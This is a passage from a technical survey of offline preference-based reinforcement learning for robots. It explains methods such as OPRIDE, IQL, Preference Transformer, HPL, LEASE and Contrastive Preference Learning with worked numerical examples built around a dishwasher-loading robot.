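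The method explores uncertain rewards but avoids uncertain transitions, where the simulated trajectories are likely to be wrong. The table shows how many labels each approach needed to come within 20 points of the best score on a 100-point scale. The last column is for an online method that could act in the real environment.

| Task | OPRL, choosing by disagreement | Sim-OPRL | Online method |
|---|---|---|---|
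| Small artificial problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Maze of four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Simulated running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis simulation | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Pace and colleagues also prove that Sim-OPRL can learn rewards without recordings that cover the good policy's behaviour, though it still needs that coverage to learn the transitions. If errors in the learned environment model account for $\epsilon_T$ of the total allowed shortfall $\epsilon$, the number of labels grows as $1/(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2$. With 20 points allowed, learning requires four times as many labels if the model's errors use up 10 points than if the model is perfect.

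Simulated trajectories are useful in medicine because doctors could judge invented patient records instead of private ones. They are harder to use for the kitchen robot, because the learned environment would have to produce videos realistic enough for people to judge. If a glass passed through the rack in a video, a person's answer would be meaningless.

OPRIDE avoids this problem by choosing real clips from the recordings. It trains several reward models and, for each one, a value function $V$ that estimates the long-run reward. It then picks the clips A and B that maximise

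$$\left|\left[V_i(A)-V_j(A)\right]-\left[V_i(B)-V_j(B)\right]\right|$$

for two value functions $i$ and $j$. If the first gives the clips values of 5 and 3 and the second gives them 2 and 4, the score is $|3-(-1)|=4$, and a judge's answer would support one over the other. If the second gives them 8 and 6, the score is 0, because both value functions favour clip A by 2 points.

With ten labels per task, OPRIDE averaged 67.3 on ten robot-arm tasks (the paper reports an average of 65.3, but its ten task scores give 67.3), while OPRL averaged 30.4. In a set of mazes for a simulated four-legged robot, OPRIDE averaged 57 and OPRL 27. The comparison put OPRL at a disadvantage, since apparently seven of its ten questions were random and it chose only three. OPRL's rewards also hurt performance on some tasks. On an object-pushing task, OPRL scored 10.6, OPRIDE scored 59.1, and training with a reward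 of zero everywhere scored 57.5. OPRIDE's large lead over OPRL on that task is therefore little evidence of the value of its questions.

A better test changed only how OPRIDE chose its questions. Over seven tasks, the average score was 58.1 with random questions, 56.8 with questions chosen by disagreement about rewards, and 83.5 with OPRIDE's questions. Most of the gain came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, where the other two methods nearly failed.

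Yang and colleagues also recruited 15 people with gaming experience, who each compared 50 pairs of clips for each of five Atari games. OPRIDE beat OPRL on all five, scoring 257 points to OPRL's 126 on Breakout. This suggests that its advantage holds when people make mistakes in their comparisons, at least in games whose aims everyone understands. For the kitchen robot, OPRIDE looks like the most practical of the three methods, since it needs neither practice nor convincing simulated video.

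### Reusing comparisons from earlier tasks

People may want similar things in different tasks, such as direct movements and a steady grip. PrefO2O is designed to reuse these preferences so that a new task needs no human labels. Wang and colleagues collected 100 human comparisons for each of a few earlier tasks and used them to train an encoder that represents how the two clips in a pair differ. This representation is meant to be comparable across tasks and robots.

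For a new task, the method matches each unlabelled pair with earlier pairs whose clips differ in similar ways. The labels of those earlier pairs count as votes, with closer matches counting for more. The resulting label's weight in training depends on how strongly the votes agree and how closely the new pair resembles the earlier data. If the winning label has 80% of the vote and the resemblance factor is 0.37, the weight is about 0.3.

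Only the work on the earlier tasks is offline. In the new task, the current policy keeps acting, and the method labels clips of the policy's latest attempts. Wang and colleagues trained policies this way in simulation and then moved them to a real robot arm. The arm stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10. PEARL, an earlier method that matches raw movements instead of learned representations, succeeded in 2 trials of the first task and 1 of the second. With so few trials, 7 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

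When the earlier labels came from a different kind of robot, PrefO2O's performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o's labels also became far less accurate in this setting. This is puzzling because GPT-4o judged only images of the new task and did not use the earlier labels, so this part of the comparison needs checking.

The kitchen robot's makers could use PrefO2O only with a good simulator or a robot that can practise safely. PrefO2O's matching step might also work on stored clips of the new task, but these experiments didn't test that.

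### Partial return and regret

All of these methods need an assumption about what a comparison measures. The usual assumption is that people compare partial returns, the total reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret instead. Let $V^*(s)$ be the expected total reward from state $s$ if the agent acts optimally, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the same total if it first takes action $a$. The regret of a clip is

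$$\text{regret}=\sum_t\left[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

and the probability of preferring clip A to clip B is $\sigma(\text{regret}_B-\text{regret}_A)$. An optimal action adds nothing to regret, and any worse action adds to it.

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal, with a discount factor of 0.9. From three steps away, the reward arrives on the third step, so $V^*$ is $0.9^2=0.81$. From four steps away, it is 0.729. The table compares two clips that each show a single step starting three steps from the goal.

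| Step | Partial return | $Q^*$ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0 |
| Away from the goal | 0 | 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656 | 0.154 |

The partial-return model predicts that people would choose each clip half the time. The regret model predicts that they would choose the step towards the goal 54% of the time. If the goal were worth 10 instead of 1, the regret model's prediction would rise to 82%, while the partial-return model would still predict an even split.

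The models also differ when luck is involved. If the kitchen robot releases a glass correctly but it tips over, the bad result lowers the partial return but doesn't raise the regret, because the action was right given what the robot could control. Partial return can also be high for a foolish action that happened to turn out well, such as buying a winning lottery ticket.

The two models make the same predictions when the environment is deterministic, both clips start from the same state, and both run to the end of the episode. Comparisons between two complete chatbot answers to the same prompt meet all three conditions, so they can't show which model is right for clips of a robot.

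Knox and colleagues prove that, if people follow the regret model, unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips are enough to identify the optimal policies. They prove that the partial-return model can fail in three situations:

- **Judges never make random errors.** Suppose a safe action gives 0, while a gamble gives either −10 or a prize with equal probability. Judges rank the prize first and the loss last whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10.
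- **Episodes can end at different times.** Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length. Yet changing −1 per step to +1 would turn a robot that hurries to finish into one that avoids finishing.
- **Each clip contains one action.** Partial return then doesn't depend on the discount factor, so comparisons can't reveal how much the future should count.

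The regret model assumes that judges can recognise good decisions, which becomes less likely as the task gets harder. Someone who has never loaded this dishwasher may not realise that the pan will be in the way.

### Testing the two models on people

Knox and colleagues tested both models with a simple game on a 10-by-10 grid. A delivery van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move subtracted 1 or 2 points depending on the road surface, with small bonuses for coins and penalties for roadblocks.

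The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They explained the points as dollar amounts and had each person drive the van before judging 40 to 50 pairs of clips. They removed people who did badly on a test of the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

The regret model predicted held-out answers better than the partial return model, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing would give 0.69. These losses correspond roughly to giving each recorded answer a probability of 57%, 54% and 50% respectively, so neither model predicted individual choices well. People also cared about where a clip began and ended. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, they tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more.

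Knox and colleagues then learned reward functions from separate portions of the data. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to nearly optimal driving. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the partial-return model's results. Without that batch, the partial-return model led to policies worse than choosing moves at random.

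This is good evidence that people consider more than the reward within a clip. It is weaker evidence about how people judge real robots, since these participants had learned the exact value of every event and could see the whole map. Regret is also much harder to calculate outside a small grid, because $V^*$ and $Q^*$ depend on the reward function being learned. Contrastive Preference Learning uses the regret model to train a policy directly from comparisons, without learning a reward function first.

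### Mistaking advantage for reward

Suppose people judge clips by regret, but developers fit the usual partial-return model to their answers. The regret and partial-return models both add up one number per step and compare the totals, so the fitting procedure is identical, but the network learns an estimate of the optimal advantage, $Q^*-V^*$, instead of the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) studies what happens when developers then use this estimate as the reward.

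If the estimates are exact, the mistake does little harm. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so for any discount factor, a policy gets the highest total only by acting optimally. This may explain why the partial-return model often works well despite describing people poorly. But the reinforcement learning that follows is unnecessary, because picking the action with the highest advantage in each state is already optimal.

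The mistake can become serious when the estimates contain errors. Suppose every estimate in the corridor is 0.2 too high, which comparisons between clips of equal length can't detect. A step towards the goal now scores 0.2, and a step back from distance 2 scores 0.029. Starting at distance 3, an agent that walks to the goal collects a discounted total of 0.54, while one that moves back and forth between distances 3 and 2 forever collects 1.19. Reinforcement learning on these scores would therefore train the agent never to reach the goal, although picking the highest-scoring action at each step would still take it straight there.

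Knox and colleagues show that using the estimates as rewards can change the result only if the highest estimate in some state isn't 0. The damage depends on how much reward the agent can collect by going round in a loop. Subtracting the highest estimate in each state would prevent the problem in the corridor. This subtraction needs more care when the agent is trained offline, because the highest estimate may belong to an action that no recording contains, such as hooking the gripper inside the rim of a glass.

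This interpretation also helps to make sense of the common practice of training chatbots for long conversations to maximise the score of each reply separately, ignoring later turns. This is short-sighted if the score is a reward, but correct if it is an advantage, because an advantage already includes the reply's effects on later turns.

### Helping judges answer the intended question

Developers can change the model they fit to people's answers, but they can also try to change how people judge clips. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or question design can influence which they judge.

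The kitchen robot's makers could ask judges which clip shows better decisions, given what the robot could know, and tell them to ignore luck. They could also let judges steer the arm for a few minutes first, as the van study let people drive. To get judgements of outcomes instead, they should ask which clip leaves the kitchen in a better state.

Researchers can check whether their instructions to judges worked by using a few dozen test pairs for which judging the decision and judging the outcome give different answers. One clip might show a glass that is released carefully but tips over, and the other a glass that is released carelessly but happens to stay upright. Judges who prefer the careful release are judging decisions, so the regret model suits their answers better.

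## Learning a reward model, then a policy

The most common way to turn comparisons into a control policy is to fit a reward model to the labelled clips, then train a policy on the model's scores for all the recordings. A few hundred labels can be very useful, because policy training also uses recordings that nobody judged. The main weakness is that this training favours actions with high predicted rewards, including those whose rewards the model overestimates.

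### From 200 labels to 300,000 rewards

The kitchen robot's makers would go through four steps:

1. Build a small network that takes a state and an action and outputs a reward.
2. Fit the network to the judges' choices with the Bradley-Terry model, using the sum of its rewards over each clip.
3. Run the finished network over every recorded step.
4. Hand the recordings and their new rewards to an ordinary offline reinforcement-learning algorithm, which treats the rewards as true.

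The 200 pairs contain at most 10,000 different actions, so about 97% of the rewards are for actions that no judge saw.

Comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine whether a constant should be added to every reward, but that constant can greatly affect the learned policy. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* reports that some policies for simulated walking and hopping robots did far worse unless the reward network's last layer ruled out negative rewards. Episodes in these tasks end when the robot falls, and the researchers suspect that negative rewards taught the robots to fall early.

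### Implicit Q-Learning

Many of these experiments use Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) for the last step. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, designed it to avoid a problem with ordinary Q-learning, which trains a network $Q(s,a)$ to match

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The maximum covers every possible action, including unrecorded ones such as the grasp inside the rim of a glass. If the network overrates one of these, the maximum selects it, and the error spreads to the steps that lead there.

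IQL replaces the maximum with a second network, $V(s)$, which sees only the state. It learns by minimising a lopsided squared error over the recorded actions:

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}\left[w\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))^2\right],\qquad w=\begin{cases}\tau & \text{if } Q(s,a)\ge V(s)\\ 1-\tau & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The solution is called an expectile. With $\tau=0.5$ it is the ordinary average. With $\tau=0.9$, errors on actions valued above $V$ count nine times as much as errors on those valued below it, which pulls $V$ towards the value of the best recorded actions.

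Suppose the arm is holding a wet glass above the rack. In one recording out of ten it lowers the glass before letting go, which is worth 1, and in the others it lets go at once, which is worth 0. The average value is 0.1, but the expectile is 0.5 for $\tau=0.9$ and 0.92 for $\tau=0.99$. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that $V$ approaches the value of the best action in the data as $\tau$ approaches 1. However, training gets harder as $\tau$ increases.

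The Q network then learns from an ordinary squared error:

$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}\left[(r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a))^2\right]$$

Keeping the two losses separate keeps the algorithm from overvaluing actions that succeed by luck. If a carelessly dropped glass happens to land upright, an asymmetric loss on the outcome would treat the drop as a good action. The squared error averages over lucky and unlucky landings, and the optimistic, asymmetric loss applies only to the choice between actions.

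Finally, the policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\beta\,[Q(s,a)-V(s)]\right)\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

The difference $Q-V$ estimates the advantage. In the glass example with $V=0.5$ and $\beta=3$, lowering the glass gets a weight of 4.48 and dropping it gets 0.22. The policy would then lower the glass 69% of the time, up from 10% in the recordings. With $\beta=10$, it would lower the glass more than 99.9% of the time.

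IQL never evaluates an action that is absent from the data, because $V$ takes no action as input and both $Q$ and the policy train only on recorded actions. The trained policy can still produce a new action. In the original version, it outputs a Gaussian distribution centred on one action, so if half the operators steered left around a bowl and half steered right, the policy could learn to drive the arm straight into the bowl.

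Repeating the two value updates passes high value estimates back to earlier states, even between episodes. For example, one operator may have stacked plates well and then broken a glass, while another stacked badly but handled the glasses well. If the two recordings pass through similar states, IQL can learn to follow the first operator up to that point and the second afterwards, which researchers call stitching.

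Kostrikov and colleagues tested it with true rewards on mazes for a four-legged robot, where few or no recordings of the larger mazes show a good route from start to goal. They also tested it on walking, running and hopping robots, whose data includes many nearly optimal episodes. The table gives average scores on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The one-step method estimates the value of the recorded behaviour and improves on that behaviour once. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) lowers its value estimates for actions outside the data.

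| Method | Six mazes | Nine locomotion datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating all recordings | 16.7 | 51.9 |
| One-step method | 20.9 | 76.1 |
| CQL | 50.6 | 77.6 |
| IQL | 63.0 | 76.9 |

The differences are large only in the mazes, where stitching matters. IQL also takes only about 20 minutes to run a million updates on one graphics card.

IQL is sensitive to reward normalisation and the choice of $\tau$, however. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), leaving out reward normalisation cut its total score by 17%, and setting $\tau$ too high cut it by 16%. Learned rewards have no natural scale, so two teams that normalise them differently can easily get different results from the same comparisons.

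### Rewards that depend on the past

The standard reward model sees one step at a time and gives every step in a clip equal weight. People watching a clip remember what came before, and one collision may matter more to them than twenty smooth movements. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, score a clip of $H$ steps as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t$$

where the reward $\hat r_t$ depends on all the steps up to $t$, and the importance weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip. The weights add up to 1. Suppose 24 movements have a reward of 0.5 each and a collision has −2. With equal weights the clip scores 0.4, but if the collision gets half the weight, the score falls to −0.75. Once the network has learned from the comparisons, policy training uses only the rewards and discards the weights.

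The researchers themselves labelled between 100 and 1,000 random pairs of clips per dataset. This took at most ten minutes for most datasets and one to two hours for the rest. They then trained policies with IQL. The baselines were a standard reward model and a recurrent network, which uses earlier steps but weights them equally. The last row gives success rates as percentages.

| Tasks | Standard reward | Recurrent reward | Preference Transformer | True reward |
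|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mazes | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Four walking and hopping datasets | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Four robot-arm datasets | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

Preference Transformer helped most in the mazes, where the weights peaked at critical moments such as a turn towards the goal or a fall. With 300 human answers, it also trained the hopping robot to do double backflips. A standard reward model failed at this, presumably because a single step doesn't show how many times the robot has flipped.

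The walking and hopping result is less secure. *Hindsight Preference Learning* reimplemented both methods on the same four datasets, and the standard model averaged 77.7 to Preference Transformer's 80.6. This cut Preference Transformer's lead from 21 points to about 3. On one hopping dataset, the standard model's score rose from 11.6 to 64.3. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from implementation details.

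History-dependent rewards also complicate policy learning. The IQL networks in these experiments took only the current state as input, so they couldn't fully predict a reward that depended on earlier states.

### Credit that depends on what happens next

Judges may also prefer a clip because of a lucky outcome. A standard reward model then gives some of the credit for that outcome to the action before it, even if the action usually ends badly. *Hindsight Preference Learning* (HPL) illustrates this with a gamble that succeeds 10% of the time and a safe action that always gives a reward of 0. In a set of four comparisons, three of the five clips that show the gamble end well. The researchers trained a standard reward model on these comparisons 500 times. It predicted every label correctly in every run, but rated the gamble above the safe action in almost half.

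HPL separates the action from the luck in three steps:

1. A network learns from the unlabelled recordings to compress the next few steps into a short code, and to predict which codes are likely after each action.
2. The reward model learns from the comparisons, with the code for what actually happened next as an extra input.
3. To score a recorded action, HPL samples 20 likely futures and averages the rewards.

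If the gamble gets a reward of 1 when it succeeds and −1 when it fails, and the unlabelled data reflects the true odds, the gamble's average reward is −0.8. The reward model will then favour the safe action.

The main tests on walking and hopping robots used 100 or 500 of the human labels that Kim and colleagues released, depending on the dataset. The same collection supplied labels for a simulated hand that turns a pen. All methods in the table except imitation used IQL.

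| Training | Walking and hopping | Pen, human recordings | Pen, human and imitated recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating preferred clips | 9.2 | 36.4 | 31.1 |
| Standard reward model | 77.7 | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| Preference Transformer | 80.6 | 11.2 | 11.9 |
| HPL | 90.0 | 70.9 | 33.1 |
| True reward | 99.7 | 78.5 | 83.4 |

HPL's score of 70.9 averages five runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23. HPL barely beat imitation on the mixed pen data. It also did better than the standard model on robot-arm tasks with 100 to 1,000 labels from a scripted judge.

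The futures in these experiments covered only five steps, or one second for the kitchen robot. That is long enough to capture a glass tipping over, but not a badly placed pan blocking the plates forty seconds later. Using longer futures helped up to a point, after which scores fluctuated and fell, probably because longer futures are harder to compress. The futures also reflect what the operators usually did next, so HPL could undervalue a good grip if the operators tended to fumble after it.

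### Generating extra comparisons

When labels are scarce, a reward model can label new pairs for its own training. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) learns a model of the environment from the recordings and runs the current policy inside it to produce new clips. Three reward models trained on the human labels then label pairs of these clips. LEASE keeps a pair only if the models' average confidence is high and their predictions are close.

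Suppose LEASE requires an average confidence of at least 0.85 and a standard deviation of at most 0.05. If the models estimate the probability that the first clip is better as 0.93, 0.95 and 0.97, LEASE keeps the pair. If they estimate it as 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, LEASE discards the pair because the standard deviation of 0.13 is too large, even though the average of 0.88 is high enough.

The researchers compared 100 labels with the full set of 2,000 from an earlier study. Crowd workers had supplied the labels for the locomotion tasks, and a program using the true reward had supplied those for the hand tasks.

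| Tasks and algorithm | 2,000 labels | 100 labels | 100 labels with LEASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, CQL | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| Locomotion, IQL | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Robot hand, CQL | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| Robot hand, IQL | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

LEASE recovered most of the performance lost from having fewer labels in three of the four rows, but only about a tenth of it in the locomotion tests with IQL. Most of the loss in those tests came from two datasets that mix expert and mediocre behaviour. On the hopping dataset, training with 2,000 labels gave a score of 94.3, while training with 100 gave about 56 with or without LEASE. The researchers attribute this to the narrow range of behaviour in these datasets, which also limits the variety of the generated clips.

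The filter raised the accuracy of the generated labels only from 85.4% to 87.4% in a test on hand tasks, but using generated pairs without it could be worse than using none. On the mixed dataset for a running robot, IQL scored 59.1 with no generated pairs, 54.5 with unfiltered ones and 60.2 with filtered ones. LEASE did almost as well with 20 labels as with 100, which the paper attributes to the simple rewards in these tasks. Some of the benchmarks need hardly any reward information, as the hopping robot trained on a constant reward showed.

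### Restricting the actions

PRC, a two-step method by Xu and colleagues, limits the policy's actions without changing the reward model. It first trains a network to imitate the recorded actions, then lets the policy adjust each imitated action by at most a fixed amount. If the network would turn a joint by 0.10 radians and the limit is 0.05, the policy can choose any turn from 0.05 to 0.15 radians. The policy therefore cannot choose a grasp that differs greatly from the usual one, however highly the reward model scores it.

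The tests used nine locomotion datasets with a million comparisons each, far more than people could realistically supply. A program generated the labels from the true rewards, with random errors that followed the Bradley-Terry model.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 48.8 |
| Learned reward, no restriction | 57.9 |
| Learned reward, KL penalty | 58.9 |
| Learned reward, IQL | 65.3 |
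| PRC | 74.4 |
| True reward, IQL | 81.2 |

The comparison with the KL penalty is the most informative, because both methods started from imitation learning and used the same reward model. In that comparison, the hard limit worked much better than the penalty. PRC's lead over IQL is less informative, because PRC trained in the simulator while IQL learned only from recorded data. Xu and colleagues also reported the best policy each method produced at any point in training. Picking that policy requires the true scores, which the makers of a real robot wouldn't have.

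### How policy training amplifies reward errors

Suppose 20 actions are equally good, but the reward model's scores for them contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. A policy that picks the highest score will, on average, pick an action whose score is 0.19 too high. The errors average zero over all 20 actions, so the overestimate comes from picking the highest score. With fewer labels, both the errors and the overestimate are larger.

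Long tasks make this worse. If a policy learns a way of moving that the reward model scores 0.1 too high at every step, the errors add up to about 9.5 over a 300-step episode with a discount factor of 0.99.

Liu and colleagues measure the amplification by dividing the average reward error on the policy's actions by the average error on the recordings. If the reward model is 0.02 too high on the recordings and 0.2 too high on the policy's actions, the ratio is 10. Their bound on how far the policy can fall short of the recorded behaviour grows with this ratio and as the discount factor approaches 1.

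In some runs where Xu and colleagues did not restrict the policy's actions, its score under the learned reward rose while its true score fell. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave the same pretrained system either true or learned rewards for two tasks with a simulated walking robot. The learned rewards clustered in the middle of the range, and the policies they produced did much worse than those produced with true rewards.

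IQL reduces the danger because it asks the reward model only about recorded actions. It can't remove it, since the model may still overrate a recorded action that no judge saw. Researchers have tested several further remedies:

- **Ensembles.** In the LEASE tests, requiring agreement between reward models as well as confidence raised label accuracy from 86.0% to 87.4%, while requiring agreement alone didn't help. This is weak support.
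- **Pessimistic scores.** Developers can lower the reward wherever the model is uncertain. Yang and colleagues tested this in their OPRIDE experiments with ten labels per task. On seven robot-arm tasks it averaged 46.6, against 45.8 for Preference Transformer without it. In their main set of ten arm tasks it cut the average from 31.5 to 25.1, and on one pushing task from 74.8 to 3.4. With so few labels, a reward model may be uncertain almost everywhere, so the penalty could wipe out useful information.
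- **Restricted actions.** PRC's 15-point lead over the KL penalty is good evidence for a hard limit, at least when labels are plentiful and the policy can practise in a simulator.
- **Shorter horizons.** OPRIDE uses a smaller discount factor at the steps where its value networks disagree most. This was already in place when it averaged 58.1 with random questions on the same seven tasks.

The last remedy, a smaller discount factor, has the best support when labels are scarce, and values between 0.7 and 0.8 worked well. At 0.8, the error of 0.1 per step adds up to 0.5. But rewards 20 steps away then count for about 1%, so the badly placed pan could stop affecting what a robot does. The method is pessimistic only if future values are positive. If a state is worth −10, a discount factor of 0.8 turns this into −8 and makes the state look better.

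Yang, Hsu and colleagues suggest leaving out the separate reward network. They first train a system on unlabelled recordings to predict which states each action leads to, and to produce good behaviour for many possible rewards. A list of a few hundred numbers tells the system which reward to pursue, and they use the comparisons mainly to find that list. They report better results with fewer labels than earlier methods. The approach still assumes that a reward explains the judges' choices, but it needs the labels to determine much less.

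### When two stages are worth the trouble

Learning a reward model first makes most sense when labels are few and unlabelled recordings are plentiful. With 100 or 500 labels, imitating the preferred clips scored 9 on the walking and hopping datasets, while a standard reward model with IQL scored 78. The recordings should also contain good parts of different episodes that the policy can join together. In the mazes, policies trained on Preference Transformer's rewards scored within 10 points of those trained on the true reward, so human comparisons can supply good enough rewards for joining episodes in this way.

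Learning a reward model first is less attractive when the recordings already show skilled behaviour. On the pen task, imitating the preferred clips beat using the standard reward model by 22 points with human recordings and by 17 with mixed recordings. Developers should therefore train an imitation policy for comparison.

The kitchen robot fits the first description fairly well, with 200 labels, 1,000 episodes and operators of varying skill. Its makers could start with a standard reward model and IQL, and watch the highest-scoring recorded clips before training the policy. If those clips show risky moves that happened to end well, HPL would be a sensible next step. If they show good movements at the wrong moment, such as closing the dishwasher door before the last plate is in, the reward model probably needs the history as input.

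## Training a control policy directly from comparisons

The kitchen robot's makers have to train four networks if they use a reward model and Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), and errors in the reward model can cause errors in the other three. Several methods instead train the policy directly on the comparisons, as DPO does for language models. The best developed is Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), which assumes that people judge clips by regret rather than partial return. Direct methods are simpler and take less compute to run, and they do well when the recordings contain skilled behaviour. They are less reliable when the policy has to piece good behaviour together from mediocre episodes.

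### From regret to a loss on actions

Under the regret model, a judge prefers the clip whose actions gave up less value. What an action gives up is its optimal advantage $A^*$ with the sign reversed, so the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$P(1\succ 2)=\sigma\left(\sum_{\text{clip 1}}\gamma^tA^*(s_t,a_t)-\sum_{\text{clip 2}}\gamma^tA^*(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

Developers could fit a network to $A^*$ as if it were a reward. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, replace it with the policy instead. They assume that the ideal agent maximises its reward plus a bonus of $-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$ at each step, which pays it for keeping its choices varied. In every state, this agent faces the same kind of trade-off as in the DPO derivation, and the solution has the same form:

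$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\alpha)}{\exp(V^*(s)/\alpha)},\qquad V^*(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\alpha)$$

Taking logarithms gives $\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, which is the optimal advantage. Suppose $Q^*$ is 1 for lowering a wet glass into the rack and 0 for letting go of it at once, and $\alpha=0.5$. Then $V^*$ is 1.06, and the best policy lowers the glass 88% of the time. The advantage of lowering it is $1-1.06=-0.06$, which equals $0.5\times\log 0.88$. The advantage of letting go is $-1.06$, or $0.5\times\log 0.12$.

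The last step puts the network under training in the place of $\pi^*$. Writing + for the preferred clip and − for the other, the CPL loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}=-\log\sigma\left(\alpha\sum_{+}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)-\alpha\sum_{-}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right)$$

In an example with two actions per clip and $\alpha = \gamma = 1$, the policy gives the preferred clip's actions log-probabilities of −0.2 and −0.5, and the other clip's actions −0.3 and −1.2. These sum to −0.7 and −1.5, a difference of 0.8, so the loss is about 0.371. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred clip's actions more likely relative to the other clip's. This is ordinary supervised learning and doesn't use a reward model or value network.

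DPO is the special case where each clip is one action long and both clips start from the same state. If the episode ends after that action, the action's advantage is $r(s,a)-V^*(s)$. Both clips have the same $V^*(s)$, so it cancels, leaving only the difference in reward. Replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty for diverging from a reference policy turns $\log\pi_\theta$ into the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which gives the DPO loss. Making the same replacement for longer clips gives a multi-step version of DPO, which Hejna and colleagues also tested.

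CPL can compare clips from different states because the regret model subtracts the value of each state. In DPO the corresponding term is $\beta\log Z$, which cancels only if the two responses share a prompt. CPL's approach works only if the judges also account for the starting state. If they prefer a clip because the table was nearly clear at the start, CPL will wrongly attribute that preference to the robot's movements.

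Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy if judges follow the regret model and supply unlimited comparisons. They also prove that, with any amount of data, CPL learns the optimal policy for some reward function. The second guarantee is weaker than it sounds because their proof uses $\alpha\log\pi$ itself as the reward. Any policy that gives every action some probability, including one that breaks glasses, is optimal under the reward built from its own probabilities. But it is useful that a policy's probabilities must add up to 1, because this prevents the network from making every advantage 0.2 too high, the error that kept the corridor agent walking back and forth.

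### Keeping the policy near the recordings

The CPL loss depends only on the difference between two sums, so it places no limit on actions that no clip contains. Suppose that the recordings show the arm gripping a glass on its left side or its right side, and that judges prefer each grip half the time. Nobody recorded a grip inside the rim. With $\alpha=1$, two very different policies have the same loss:

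| Left side | Right side | Inside the rim | Plain loss | Loss with a bias of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.881 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.693 | 1.426 |

The last column uses the remedy that worked best in the experiments of Hejna and colleagues. It multiplies the rejected clip's sum by a bias $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}(\lambda)}=-\log\sigma\left(\alpha\sum_{+}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)-\lambda\alpha\sum_{-}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right)$$

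Raising all four log-probabilities in the earlier pair of two-action clips by 0.1 makes each recorded action about 11% more likely, at the expense of unrecorded ones. The sums become −0.5 and −1.3, but their difference is still 0.8, so the plain loss stays at 0.371. With $\lambda=0.5$, the margin inside $\sigma$ rises from $-0.7+0.75=0.05$ to $-0.5+0.65=0.15$, and the loss falls from about 0.668 to 0.621. Making all the recorded actions more likely together therefore lowers the loss, even though some are in the rejected clip, because the preferred actions have twice the weight.

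Even with the bias, training can move the policy past the recorded actions. In the robot-arm experiments, the policy chose movements with a fixed spread around a central movement, and Hejna and colleagues used minus the squared distance from that centre as the log-probability. Suppose both clips in a pair pass through the same state, and the arm turns a joint by 0.10 radians in the preferred clip and by 0.06 in the other. With $\lambda=0.5$, the loss from that state is lowest when the central movement is 0.14 radians, beyond both recorded turns. With no bias, the loss has no minimum, and training on this pair would turn the joint further and further, much like the language model that turned nearly every word into a heading.

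Hejna and colleagues also had the policy imitate the clips before training on the comparisons. This helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

### Results with a scripted judge

The main tests used six tasks from MetaWorld, a collection of simulated robot-arm problems such as opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. For each task, Hejna and colleagues recorded 2,500 episodes from a half-trained policy that succeeded between 16% and 60% of the time, depending on the task. They cut these recordings into clips of 64 steps. To label the clips, they trained a separate agent until it always succeeded, then used its value estimates to calculate each clip's regret.

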